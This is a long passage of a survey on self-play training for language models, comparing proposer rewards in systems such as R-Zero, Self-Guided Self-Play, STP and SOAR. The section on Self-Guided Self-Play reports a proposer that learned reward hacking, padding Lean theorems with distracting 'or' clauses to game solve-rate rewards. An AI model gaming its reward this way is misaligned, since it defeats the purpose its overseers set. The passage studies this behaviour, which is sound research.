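Huang and colleagues attribute the falling label accuracy to harder questions, citing as evidence that the first-iteration solver matched GPT-4o on 59% of first-iteration questions but only 47% of third-iteration ones. But unclear questions would produce the same pattern, since GPT-4o's answer to the house question would be just one more interpretation. Given how many questions were invalid by the fifth round, some of the apparent rise in difficulty was probably due to questions becoming less clear.

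Even on clear questions, majority labels can reinforce mistakes. If six of ten answers to the orderings question are 680,400, training rewards those six and makes the four correct answers less likely, so the wrong answer tends to get a larger majority next time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small model trained on its own majority answers to competition problems it almost always got wrong. Its answers to each problem came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Both studies used fixed sets of problems, so these failures can happen even without a proposer.

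The same tendency makes majority labels a poor basis for research, where the right answer to an open problem may be rare. Suppose that one of ten attempts is correct and four others give the same wrong answer. Both systems would reward the proposer highly for this problem, Absolute Zero with 0.9 and R-Zero with 0.8, but Absolute Zero would train the solver toward the correct answer and R-Zero toward the wrong one. Yang and colleagues describe several safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but note that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

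Label errors don't fully explain why R-Zero stops improving. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety or amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate and its performance began to decline after the first iteration.

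### Repairs to the reward and the question pool

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became repetitive in ways that its penalty couldn't detect. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. A proposer can therefore rephrase a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS, or return to it in a later iteration, with little or no loss of reward. When GPT-4o classified the questions, the share of new ones that duplicated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. However, GPT-4o's instructions defined duplicates broadly, to include problems that used the same core technique.

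R-Diverse compares the skills that questions exercise. A coding model turns each question into a short program for solving it, replacing names such as "apples" with generic variables. The proposer loses reward if this program closely resembles those for other questions in the batch or from earlier iterations. The solver also reviews some old questions to avoid forgetting what it has learned. After five iterations, the mathematics score was 52.59, compared with 42.9 for R-Zero. Removing the memory of earlier iterations lowered the score by about 3 points, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it by about 2.

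This penalty makes the questions better practice, but it doesn't account for the value of their answers. A technique that is new to the solver may already be standard textbook material. Using the penalty to guide research could even be harmful, because an important problem may need years of work with closely related methods. The penalty also doesn't deal with confusion. The coding model is instructed to assume the most likely meaning of an ambiguous question, so it would classify the house question as an exercise in colouring.

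Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tried to measure difficulty more accurately by using three solvers: a Llama model and two copies of a trained Qwen solver, one of which answers with more randomness. Each solver answers a question ten times, and the proposer earns an additional reward if the solvers' most common answers differ. This disagreement score is 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three differ. The total reward is min(p, 1 − p), which is half of R-Zero's reward, plus half of the disagreement score, with p calculated from all thirty answers.

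The average score on three sets of competition problems rose by 1.34 points, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by 0.60 points. The new method took about three times as many GPU hours as the R-Zero baseline. The comparison also favours the new reward because the new method used an additional round of proposer training, while the baseline had only one. Huang and colleagues found that a second round of ordinary R-Zero raised the average on the same competition benchmarks by about 0.9 points.

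Using several solvers can detect a question that is easy for one model only because of that model's habits, but the solvers' answers can also differ because they interpret a question differently. Suppose both Qwen solvers always answer 0 to the house question and Llama always answers 10 × 9¹⁹. The question would earn nothing with one Qwen solver, but with all three solvers it earns about 0.62, made up of 0.33 for the split among the thirty answers and 0.29 for the disagreement between models. Selvendran and Zhang's reward may be a better measure of difficulty, but it still counts confusion about a question's meaning as difficulty and ignores whether the question is worth solving.

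Another way to reduce the effect of confusion is to reward questions that the solver answers better with a particular kind of help. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, train models to use software tools to answer questions about images. Their proposer's reward is the solver's success rate with tools minus its success rate without them. An unclear question that confuses the solver equally in both cases gets no reward. After three rounds, their two models averaged 43.7 and 52.0, compared with 42.2 and 51.4 under R-Zero's reward. The reward reflects a human judgement that using tools is worth learning, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the answers.

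Some of the strongest evidence on how to keep training stable comes from Pu and colleagues, who compared filtering problems with grounding rewards in true answers. With their filter for Python programs, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with its other attempts did almost as well as one rewarded for correct outputs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement soon agreed almost completely on wrong answers. Giving the proposer access to true outputs sped this up, apparently because it wrote cleaner programs on which the solver's attempts could more easily agree.

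To measure how much of the damage came from ambiguity, they repeated the experiment in a small arithmetic language in which every valid program has exactly one answer. The model began at about 53%. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near that level, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%, depending on the proposer's reward. Rewarding agreement can make a solver worse even when every question is clear. With the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement reached at least 60%.

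The filter also doesn't have to be perfect. In the Python experiment, accuracy fell only from 67% to 65% when one in five faulty programs got through, but it fell below 1% when two in five did. R-Zero can't use the same filter, because running a program can't establish whether a question in English has only one reasonable meaning. Such a filter also wouldn't help a proposer choose important problems.

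## Self-Guided Self-Play: theorem proving with and without a judge of problem quality

R-Zero's proposer could earn reward for a question that was merely unclear. Formal theorem proving largely removes that problem, because every statement has one exact meaning and a program checks every proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play in this setting for about 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier experiments, and found that a proposer rewarded based on solve rate still learned to write contrived theorems that did little to help the solver. They tried to fix this by showing the proposer a hard theorem that its own theorem should help to prove, and by having another model judge the quality of its theorems.

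### Theorems that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem as a precise statement, such as "for every natural number n, n(n + 1) is even", and then writes the proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the theorem's assumptions, the axioms, or theorems it has already checked. A proposer therefore only has to write a statement, not an answer. If the statement is false, the solver never proves it and the proposer gets no reward.

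Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions can all be true at once. If they contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

Bailey and colleagues started with a large collection of grade school to undergraduate mathematics problems that models had translated into Lean. They removed theorems that existing models could disprove or easily prove, sampled 5,000 of the rest, and discarded those that GPT-5 mini considered unprovable. This left 3,323 target theorems. The targets were hard for the models, but they were exercises whose proofs mathematicians didn't need. The experiment therefore measures how well invented theorems work as practice for a goal that people have set.

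### Three copies of one model

The solver, the proposer and a judge called the Guide all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. The solver and proposer then train separately. The Guide gets a short course in formatting its scores and stays fixed after that. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
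2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the Guide's score.

The new theorems are meant to be stepping stones to the targets. The solver can't learn anything directly from a target it never proves, but it might learn a technique that the target requires by proving an easier, related theorem. For example, one target concerned the side lengths of a triangle. Late in training, the proposer wrote a related theorem that assumed the lengths came in a particular order. The solver needs that assumption to prove the target case by case.

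### The reward

The proposer's reward is a product, R = R_solve × R_guide, so a theorem has to do well on both.

If the solver proves a theorem in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of that round's proposals. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of ten proposed theorems and succeeds 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 8 times. R_solve is 0 for the two theorems it never proved and for the three it proved 7, 8 and 8 times. For the other five, it ranges from 0.375 for the easiest to 0.875 for the hardest.

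The Guide gives each theorem a relevance score from 0 to 5 and a score from 0 to 4 for how complicated its conclusion is. It also marks whether the theorem has redundant assumptions (1) or not (0). If the complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0. Otherwise,

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

which is 8 at most. The proposals below are invented to show how the formula treats different theorems for the triangle target.

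| Proposal | Proved | R_solve | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target with the sides in a fixed order | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 | 6 |
| A neat fact about prime numbers | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Five unrelated claims joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clean lemma that is still too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |

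The fact about primes has nothing to do with triangles, yet it gets half the score of the ideal stepping stone, because three of the eight points are for tidy writing. The Guide alone would tie problems to the targets fairly loosely, but the proposer also reads a target before writing. The rubric has no criterion for whether a mathematician would care about the theorem.

### What the long run achieved

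Bailey and colleagues compared Self-Guided Self-Play with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the targets. They counted a target as solved if any attempt during the run succeeded. After about 4 million attempts, ordinary training had left 1,346 targets unsolved. Self-Guided Self-Play eventually proved roughly 130 of these, or almost 10%. It had 8 million attempts, but it began making progress on them early in the run.

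They also estimated where each method would level off by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid marks the halfway point of the rise, and B sets how sharp the rise is. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% higher than for ordinary training. It passed the ordinary method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

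After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each. But in 200 rounds the small model makes 1,600 attempts at every target and trains on its successes, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better than the larger model at proving unseen theorems.

There is some direct evidence that the easier theorems helped the solver prove its targets. For the last 300 targets to be solved, the solver could train on the accompanying easier theorem increasingly often as it approached a proof of the target. We would expect this if the easier theorems were helping, but also if the solver was improving for some other reason, since it would then tend to prove the easier theorem first.

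### Removing one part at a time

| Version | Proposer reads a target | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than "No Guide", better than ordinary training |
| No targets shown | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary training |

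The last two versions also lacked the Guide, so each should be compared with the "No Guide" run. In that comparison, the targets seem much more important than the Guide. Without a Guide, a proposer that read the targets still beat ordinary training by a wide margin, while one that didn't read them brought no benefit.

The proposer that saw no targets was told to choose a random area of mathematics and write something "interesting and mathematically meaningful". Its reward depended only on the solve rate. It produced plenty of difficult, provable theorems, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove more targets.

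Freezing the proposer is a simple way to prevent it from learning bad habits. This worked for a while, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer tended to write. As the supply of useful problems shrank, the method gradually reverted to ordinary training. The proposer therefore has to keep learning as the solver improves, even though it may learn bad habits.

Another experiment switched the solver's training method to CISPO, which compares attempts at the same problem much as GRPO does. The solver's proofs quickly lost their variety, and it came to prove a theorem either every time or never. Nearly all the proposer's theorems therefore earned 0, and the proposer stopped learning. The final result was about the same as with CISPO alone. This shows that learnability depends on randomness in the solver as well as on the problem.

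### Contrived rather than easy

After about 4 million attempts, the proposer without a Guide began to produce many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. This did not help as it should have, because most of the theorems had become long lists of alternatives. The share with a conclusion containing "or" rose to more than 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

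Bailey and colleagues don't explain why theorems with "or" earn such high rewards, but the likely reason is that a solver has to choose which part to prove. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three. Consider the claim that for every natural number n, either n² + 1 is prime, or n is a perfect cube, or n(n + 1) is even. The third part is always true and easy to prove, while the other two are distractions. A solver that picks the wrong part will fail, so the theorem can have a low solve rate without containing any difficult mathematics. Adding more distractions lowers the rate further. Proposing such theorems is reward hacking, which means raising a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

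The reward favoured hard problems and gave nothing for the easiest 30%, and the proposer responded by making simple facts hard to find. Some of Absolute Zero's tangled puzzles had the same fault, which differs from the usual worry that learnability will lead a system to easy problems. Lowering the target solve rate would not fix this fault, and might make it worse.

The Guide clearly prevented the pile-up of "or" theorems. The evidence that this helped the solver is weaker. The fitted ceiling is 1.6 percentage points higher with the Guide, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the full method to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by about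 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Refitting also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

The solve rates are better evidence, because the run with the Guide was ahead at every point. But it was ahead before the other run filled up with "or" theorems, so avoiding them can't explain the whole lead. The Guide's preference for relevant theorems may have helped from the start, or the early difference may have been luck.

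The Guide's judgments depended partly on people. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric during a long trial run, in which they read the proposer's theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. The final rubric explicitly penalises conclusions with several unrelated alternatives, so people had found this exploit before the main experiment began. The Guide then applied their finding to far more theorems than they could have read, but it might not catch an exploit that no one had noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, and suggest training it on data about which invented theorems soon led to a proof of their target. That would make it similar to methods that reward measured improvement on the targets.

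### The same drift in earlier systems

Signs of this drift appeared in much shorter runs. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built Minimo, an agent that starts with only the axioms of a mathematical domain and a language model with random parameters. It learns to pose and prove conjectures, and its method of generating text guarantees that every conjecture is well formed. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper. Training lasted only five rounds, so the tendency doesn't require a long run or a model trained on human mathematics.

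Dong and Ma (2025) took precautions against it in *STP*. Their proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. It then trains on conjectures that the solver proved in at least one of 32 attempts but no more than a quarter of them. Before training, an elegance filter divides the length of the shortest proof found for each of these conjectures by the length of its statement, and discards the 20% with the lowest ratios.

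The filter is a sensible defence against padding, since a long list of alternatives with a one-line proof gets a low ratio. But it always removes a fifth of the conjectures, so if four-fifths are contrived, most of those will survive. A theorem can also have a high ratio without being important. A claim about the thousandth digit of some arbitrary large number might have a short statement and an enormous proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does.

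Dong and Ma also saw the subject matter narrow. In early experiments, most conjectures ended up being about rearranging algebraic expressions, even when the proposer had started from number theory. This happened partly because their dataset, LeanWorkbook, contains many inequalities. They corrected it by giving some conjectures more weight in training, so that the overall mix resembled the LeanWorkbook theorems the solver hadn't yet proved. This keeps the proposer close to topics that people chose, though it guides the proposer less strongly than showing it a particular target.

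STP worked well as a training method, proving 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the previous best system. Dong and Ma showed why self-play helps in a related experiment with a different proof checker, Isabelle. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved LeanWorkbook theorems succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures. On Bailey and colleagues' targets, Self-Guided Self-Play overtook STP after about a million attempts.

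The conjectures that Dong and Ma reproduce from the final round are small variations on known results. The proposer started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, and produced 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ, which has a similar proof. It also started from the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think the second conjecture might help the model connect algebra with number theory, but they doubt that anyone would put it in a dataset. They picked these examples by hand to show the quality of the conjectures, so the examples are rather stronger support for the charge that learnability favours incremental problems than most of the evidence from Absolute Zero. The design also helped keep the conjectures incremental, since the proposer is asked for a conjecture close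 to a theorem that the solver has already proved.

### Aiming at problems that are still out of reach

Self-Guided Self-Play instead starts from unsolved theorems, so its list of targets is much like Hamming's list of important problems that still need a method of attack. An easy lemma can then be valuable because it leads toward one of these targets, even if nobody would want it for its own sake.

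That value comes entirely from the target. A useful lemma would inherit some importance if the list contained open problems that mathematicians cared about, but it inherits very little from these 3,323 exercises. The method also needs targets that the solver can reach through steps the proposer can think of, and even the full run left about a third of the exercises unsolved.

A proposer can also misread what a target requires. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for programming problems. Its proposer takes a problem that the solver can't do and writes an easier version, then a harder one meant to lead back toward the original. This consistently beat Absolute Zero, which has no target problems. But the models often borrowed a problem's surface details instead of isolating the idea behind it, and a problem about the same story can look relevant while exercising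 a different skill. Jana and colleagues didn't check whether the intermediate problems led toward the target.

Another approach uses no targets and values a theorem by how much later work it supports. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* starts from axioms, searches for proofs, and keeps a library of theorems that seem useful, which it uses as lemmas in later proofs. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems written by people. Its discoveries also helped language models write proofs. Reuse is closer to scientific importance than solve rate is, because it depends on what a result makes possible. But the reuse is all within one system, so a lemma could be indispensable to a search program exploring logic that no mathematician studies. Scores for how interesting a theorem is are meant to address this problem more directly.

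### Knowing as much but reaching less

Chen and Li give a mathematical account of why many provable theorems can be less useful than a few well-chosen ones. They say a solver knows a theorem if it succeeds in proving it with probability at least p. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems if, for every solver of a given type, the success rates on the two differ by at most p/2. A solver that knows one theorem will therefore prove each of its neighbours at least p/2 of the time, which is often enough to find proofs and train on them.

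In the simplest version, the proposer moves at random from a known theorem to a neighbour. Chen and Li proved that the number of known theorems then grows exponentially if training is accurate enough and the graph is infinite and well connected. Well connected means that every finite set of theorems has links to theorems outside it in proportion to its size. But a solver can know many theorems that are minor variations on one another, such as ever longer sums, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few links of those it knows.

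A small graph of sixteen theorems shows the difference. Eight are in algebra, A1 to A8, and eight are in geometry, G1 to G8. Each theorem is linked to every other theorem in its own subject. The only link between the subjects joins A8 and G8.

- One solver knows A1 to A6. Within one link of these are A7 and A8, so its reach is 8 theorems.
- Another solver knows A1 to A3 and G1 to G3. Every theorem in both subjects is either one of these or one link away, so its reach is 16.

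Both solvers know six theorems. Teaching the first solver A7 would add to what it knows without extending its reach, whereas teaching it G1 would bring all of geometry within reach. Chen and Li interpret a link as a reasoning step that reduces an unfamiliar theorem to a known one, so a solver with greater reach should be able to prove more when it has time to reason.

They turn this into a score for a set of training theorems. Pick a theorem from the set at random, follow τ random links, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. Let π(x) be the share of its time that an endless random walk would spend at x. The diversity of the set is

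1 / Σ q(x)²/π(x),

where the sum covers every theorem in the graph. The maximum is 1, when the end points are as spread out as those of an endless walk. With τ = 1, the first solver's six theorems score 0.50 and the second solver's score 0.97. Chen and Li proved that a higher score guarantees a larger minimum reach for a solver that has learned its training set.

A proposer that moves at random is slow to find the link between subjects. Even from A8, it has only a one in eight chance of moving to geometry, and if each subject had a thousand theorems, the chance would be one in a thousand. Chen and Li's improved proposer chooses among neighbours to maximise the diversity score. From A8, the seven algebra theorems all lead mostly back to the same theorems, so it would go to G8 about half the time. For one family of graphs made of tightly linked clusters, they proved that this proposer spreads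 between clusters faster than the random one, by a factor that grows with cluster size.

The graph may explain why the extra theorems in the run without a Guide helped so little. Theorems padded with "or" may form a large cluster with few links to the targets, so a solver could master thousands of them without getting closer to a target. Nobody has tested this, and Chen and Li's paper contains no experiments. Their model also leaves out things real proposers do, such as adapting to the current solver or combining two theorems to suggest a third.

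Reach measures a solver's abilities better than the number of theorems it knows, but it gives every theorem the same weight. If a cluster contained a million variations on one sum, a solver that knew any one of them could have all the others within reach. Those variations would add far more to its score than a single link to a theorem on which a whole field depended.

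## SOAR: rewarding problems that help with a chosen set of hard ones

In Self-Guided Self-Play, a judge model scored how relevant each invented theorem looked to a target. A more direct test is to train a solver on the invented problems and measure whether it gets better at the targets. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a system called SOAR, which rewards the proposer when the solver improves on real problems that it could hardly solve before. The reward doesn't depend on how difficult the proposer's own questions are.

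### One training loop inside another

SOAR starts from two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. One is the proposer and the other is the solver, which Sundaram and colleagues call the teacher and the student. It also needs a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, which the proposer never sees. The proposer's prompt stays the same throughout. It lists seven topics, such as algebra and geometry, and asks for an original problem that takes at least two or three steps.

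Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions, each with an answer, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current solver train separately on each set for ten steps. They earn reward mainly for matching the proposer's answers, which nobody checks.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 problems from the hard set. The reward for a set of questions is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before training.
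4. The proposer trains on these rewards, with every question in a set getting the same one. The program then usually discards the trained copies and starts the next round from the same solver.

If the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right before training, and its four copies get 2, 1, 3 and 2 right afterwards, the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, which is less than one additional correct answer in 64, a trained copy replaces the starting solver. The reward then falls because the new solver has already learned what it could from the earlier questions, and the proposer has to find other useful ones. SOAR saves the question sets that led to these replacements. In the runs that Sundaram and colleagues evaluated, the saved sets contained between 128 and 256 questions, out of about 51,000 that the proposer writes in 200 rounds.

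Scoring questions this way takes a lot of compute. A round includes 16 short training runs of ten steps each, with eight questions per step and 32 attempts per question, which makes about 41,000 attempts. Estimating the solve rates of the same 256 questions from 32 attempts each would take about 8,000. A full SOAR run used 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even though the model was small by current standards.

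### Gains on the hard problems

To find hard problems, Sundaram and colleagues had the model attempt every problem in three competition collections 128 times and kept those it never solved. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each group for training and half for testing. SOAR's proposer trained only with MATH or HARP targets, so results on OlympiadBench show whether its questions help with problems from a collection not used to train it.

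The table gives the percentage of test problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. In every row except the first, the solver also trained on the hard training problems. Where OlympiadBench has two figures, the first is for MATH targets and the second for HARP targets.

| Additional practice questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
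| None, hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 128 from a proposer trained on learnability | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 128 from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| SOAR's saved questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| 128 human-written questions from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The untrained model scores above zero because 128 failures don't prove that a problem is impossible, as Sundaram and colleagues explain on the project's web page. For example, a problem that the model solves once in 400 attempts on average has a 73% chance of passing the filter and about an 8% chance of being solved in 32 new attempts. SOAR therefore made rare successes more common, which is compatible with Chae and colleagues' argument that this kind of training can't produce answers with zero probability.

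The improvement is still substantial. On MATH, the saved questions roughly doubled the share of problems solved in 32 attempts and raised single-attempt accuracy from 0.5% to 1.7%. Giving the solver four times as many attempts at the hard problems raised the 32-attempt share only to 12.4%. However, that control used much less computing than SOAR, since an ordinary run took about 96 GPU hours and a SOAR run took at least 1,500.

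Human-written questions did better than SOAR's on MATH and OlympiadBench, and about as well on HARP. SOAR is therefore most useful when nobody has a suitable collection of easier problems. Its success also depends on design details. When the proposer wrote a question and its answer in separate steps, it never got beyond one promotion, and its questions helped little or not at all.

The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. Writing useful exercises for a problem seems to be a different skill from solving it.

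### The comparison with learnability

For the comparison in the third row, Sundaram and colleagues kept SOAR's procedure but gave the proposer Absolute Zero's reward. They trained three such proposers. Questions from one led to little or no progress on any of the three collections, while questions from others were very effective practice. On MATH, the standard deviation between runs was 7.5 points, compared with 3.7 for SOAR's trained proposers. Rewarding learnability gave unreliable results, but on average it still beat training on the hard problems alone.

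Rewarding learnability also greatly reduced variety. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct concepts a collection of questions contains. For 128 questions, it was 34.9 with the untrained model, between 32.0 and 34.7 with SOAR's proposers, and 10.8 with the learnability proposers. This is probably because a learnability reward scores each question separately. A set of 64 versions of one question with a solve rate of 0.1 receives a reward of 0.9, the same as 64 different questions that are equally hard. SOAR would probably reward the repetitive set less because the solver would learn less from it.

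The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems that use learnability in practice. Absolute Zero shows its proposer earlier puzzles and prompts it for something different, and R-Zero penalises repeated wording, but the learnability version tested here had neither safeguard. It also gave every question the average reward of its set, which makes it harder to identify the questions that earned the reward. SOAR had the same limitations, but it also had information about the targets that the learnability proposers lacked. SOAR's proposers trained on MATH did no better than the learnability ones on OlympiadBench (9.0% against 9.1%), so some of the advantage may come from aiming at the right kind of problem.

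### Useful questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check whether the questions were well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether the proposer's answers were correct.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Learnability proposers | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's proposers | 70.0% | 36.5% |
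| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% |

The learnability proposers' answers were correct more often than SOAR's, probably because the solver rarely matches a wrong answer, and a question whose answer it never matches earns no reward. SOAR's questions were still better practice, even though about two-thirds of the saved ones had a wrong answer or no valid answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver that has stopped improving, a question's structure and coherence matter more than the correctness of its answer.

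The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They didn't correct the wrong answers and train again, so most of the gain may have come from the third that were correct. The saved questions were also only about one percentage point more likely to be well posed than the learnability questions, so variety is a better explanation for the difference between those two groups. The solver could learn something even from a wrong answer, because it earned a small reward for presenting its result in the required format. But solvers trained only on the hard problems earned that reward too, so it can't explain the whole gain.

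The finding does show that a question can be useful as an exercise even when its answer has no value. One saved question asks for the value of x in "f(x) = (x² + 1) / (x − 1)" without saying what f(x) equals, and gives the answer 2. It belonged to a set that helped a solver improve, but it would be worthless as research.

### Cheaper signals

*All Life is Problem Creation* (2025) applies the same principle to mazes. Its proposer designs mazes to maximise the solver's gain on a target task, and adapts them to the solver's behaviour in a few diagnostic mazes. The solver learned the target task faster from these mazes than from the target mazes themselves, even though the invented mazes were of a different kind. The paper argues that novelty and difficulty would be poor substitutes for measured gain, because a new maze can be impossible to learn from and a hard one can be irrelevant.

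Other methods, such as *CompassPlay*'s comparison of parameter changes, try to get some of this benefit without a training run for every set of questions. *GASP* instead keeps a learnability reward and steers its proposer with hard programming problems. Jana and colleagues object that measuring improvement takes a lot of compute and gives a sparse or noisy reward when the targets are very hard. GASP's proposer first writes an easier version of a target problem, which counts only if the solver gets it right in 30% to 70% of its attempts. It then writes a harder version without seeing the target again, and for this one the range is 10% to 50%.

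They chose 146 targets that ordinary training and Absolute Zero had failed to solve in 100 attempts at each checkpoint tested. Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of them at least once, although a model that solved a problem at one checkpoint often failed at the next. Some of these successes could be luck, since they had removed every problem that the earlier runs solved. But another ordinary run, trained only on the 146 targets, solved none. On separate test problems, GASP solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero.

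One of their examples shows how an invented problem can miss what makes the target hard. In the target, a man in iron armour walks across a grid and can't leave any square next to a magnet. The easier version asks for the largest connected open area in a maze, with no magnets. The harder version adds diagonal moves and more complicated walls but still leaves out the magnet rule. Either problem could earn a full learnability reward, but SOAR's reward would depend on whether practising them helped with the targets.

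In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how much training improves a solver's performance on each practice problem itself. They call this improvement "learnability" and the current solve rate "solvability". They grouped problems by starting solve rate, then split each group in half by how much the solver improved on each problem during a short trial run. In the hardest mathematics group, the solver's starting success rate was about 0.16% on both halves. Training on the more learnable half gave a peak accuracy of 43.4% on mathematics benchmarks, against 33.8% for the other half. The more learnable half also gave better results in the other two mathematics groups and in all three groups of logic puzzles.

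The usual score, p(1 − p), is about 0.0016 for both halves of the hardest group, so selecting problems by this score would exclude both. Yet the responsive half produced the highest peak of all six mathematics subsets. Its average over the whole run was lower than that of some easier subsets, which suggests that the benefit came late. A low solve rate can therefore be a poor reason to discard a problem, even when the only aim is practice.

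Zhou and colleagues turn this into a practical score by training briefly on about 3% of the available problems and testing the solver on all of them before and after. The score is

(1 − r₀) × max(0, r₁ − r₀),

where r₀ and r₁ are the solve rates before and after the trial run. A question about the result of a coin flip, which gets the highest possible score under p(1 − p), would score close to zero because practice doesn't help. A shopping problem that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 would score 0.2. The score is a better guide to practice, but it ignores whether improvement on the problem helps with anything else, and whether anyone needs the answer.

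PROPEL estimates the ordinary solve rate with fewer solver attempts. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict, from a language model's internal activity as it processes a task, whether a particular solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. The classifier was only moderately accurate, but rewarding a proposer with its predictions raised the share of coding tasks in that range from 10.1% to 20.0%. This took 22,592 solver attempts, all made before the proposer's training began. Running the solver during training instead took 53,664 attempts and raised the share to 14.0%.

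The tasks also became less varied. The share on the most common topic rose from 32% to 74%, and most tasks were now about sorting. Using the lower of two classifiers' predictions reduced that share only to 69%. Some of the repetition may come from quirks of a fixed classifier, but Sundaram and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety with measured solve rates. Wolf and colleagues mainly report how many tasks fell in the chosen range for a fixed solver, which doesn't measure how the solver responds to training or whether it progresses on any target.

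### Who chooses the targets

SOAR's reward measures how useful a set of questions is, but only for solving the chosen hard problems. It counts each of those problems equally, so a set that helps with ten routine problems can easily earn more than one that helps with a single important problem. Suppose the first set would raise the solver's success rate on each of the ten from 20% to 30%, while the second would raise its success rate on the important one from 0 to 1%. The expected gains are 1 and 0.01 correct answers, so the first set earns a hundred times as much. If the important problem is worth a thousand routine ones, weighting the gains by worth gives 1 and 10, and the second set would earn more.

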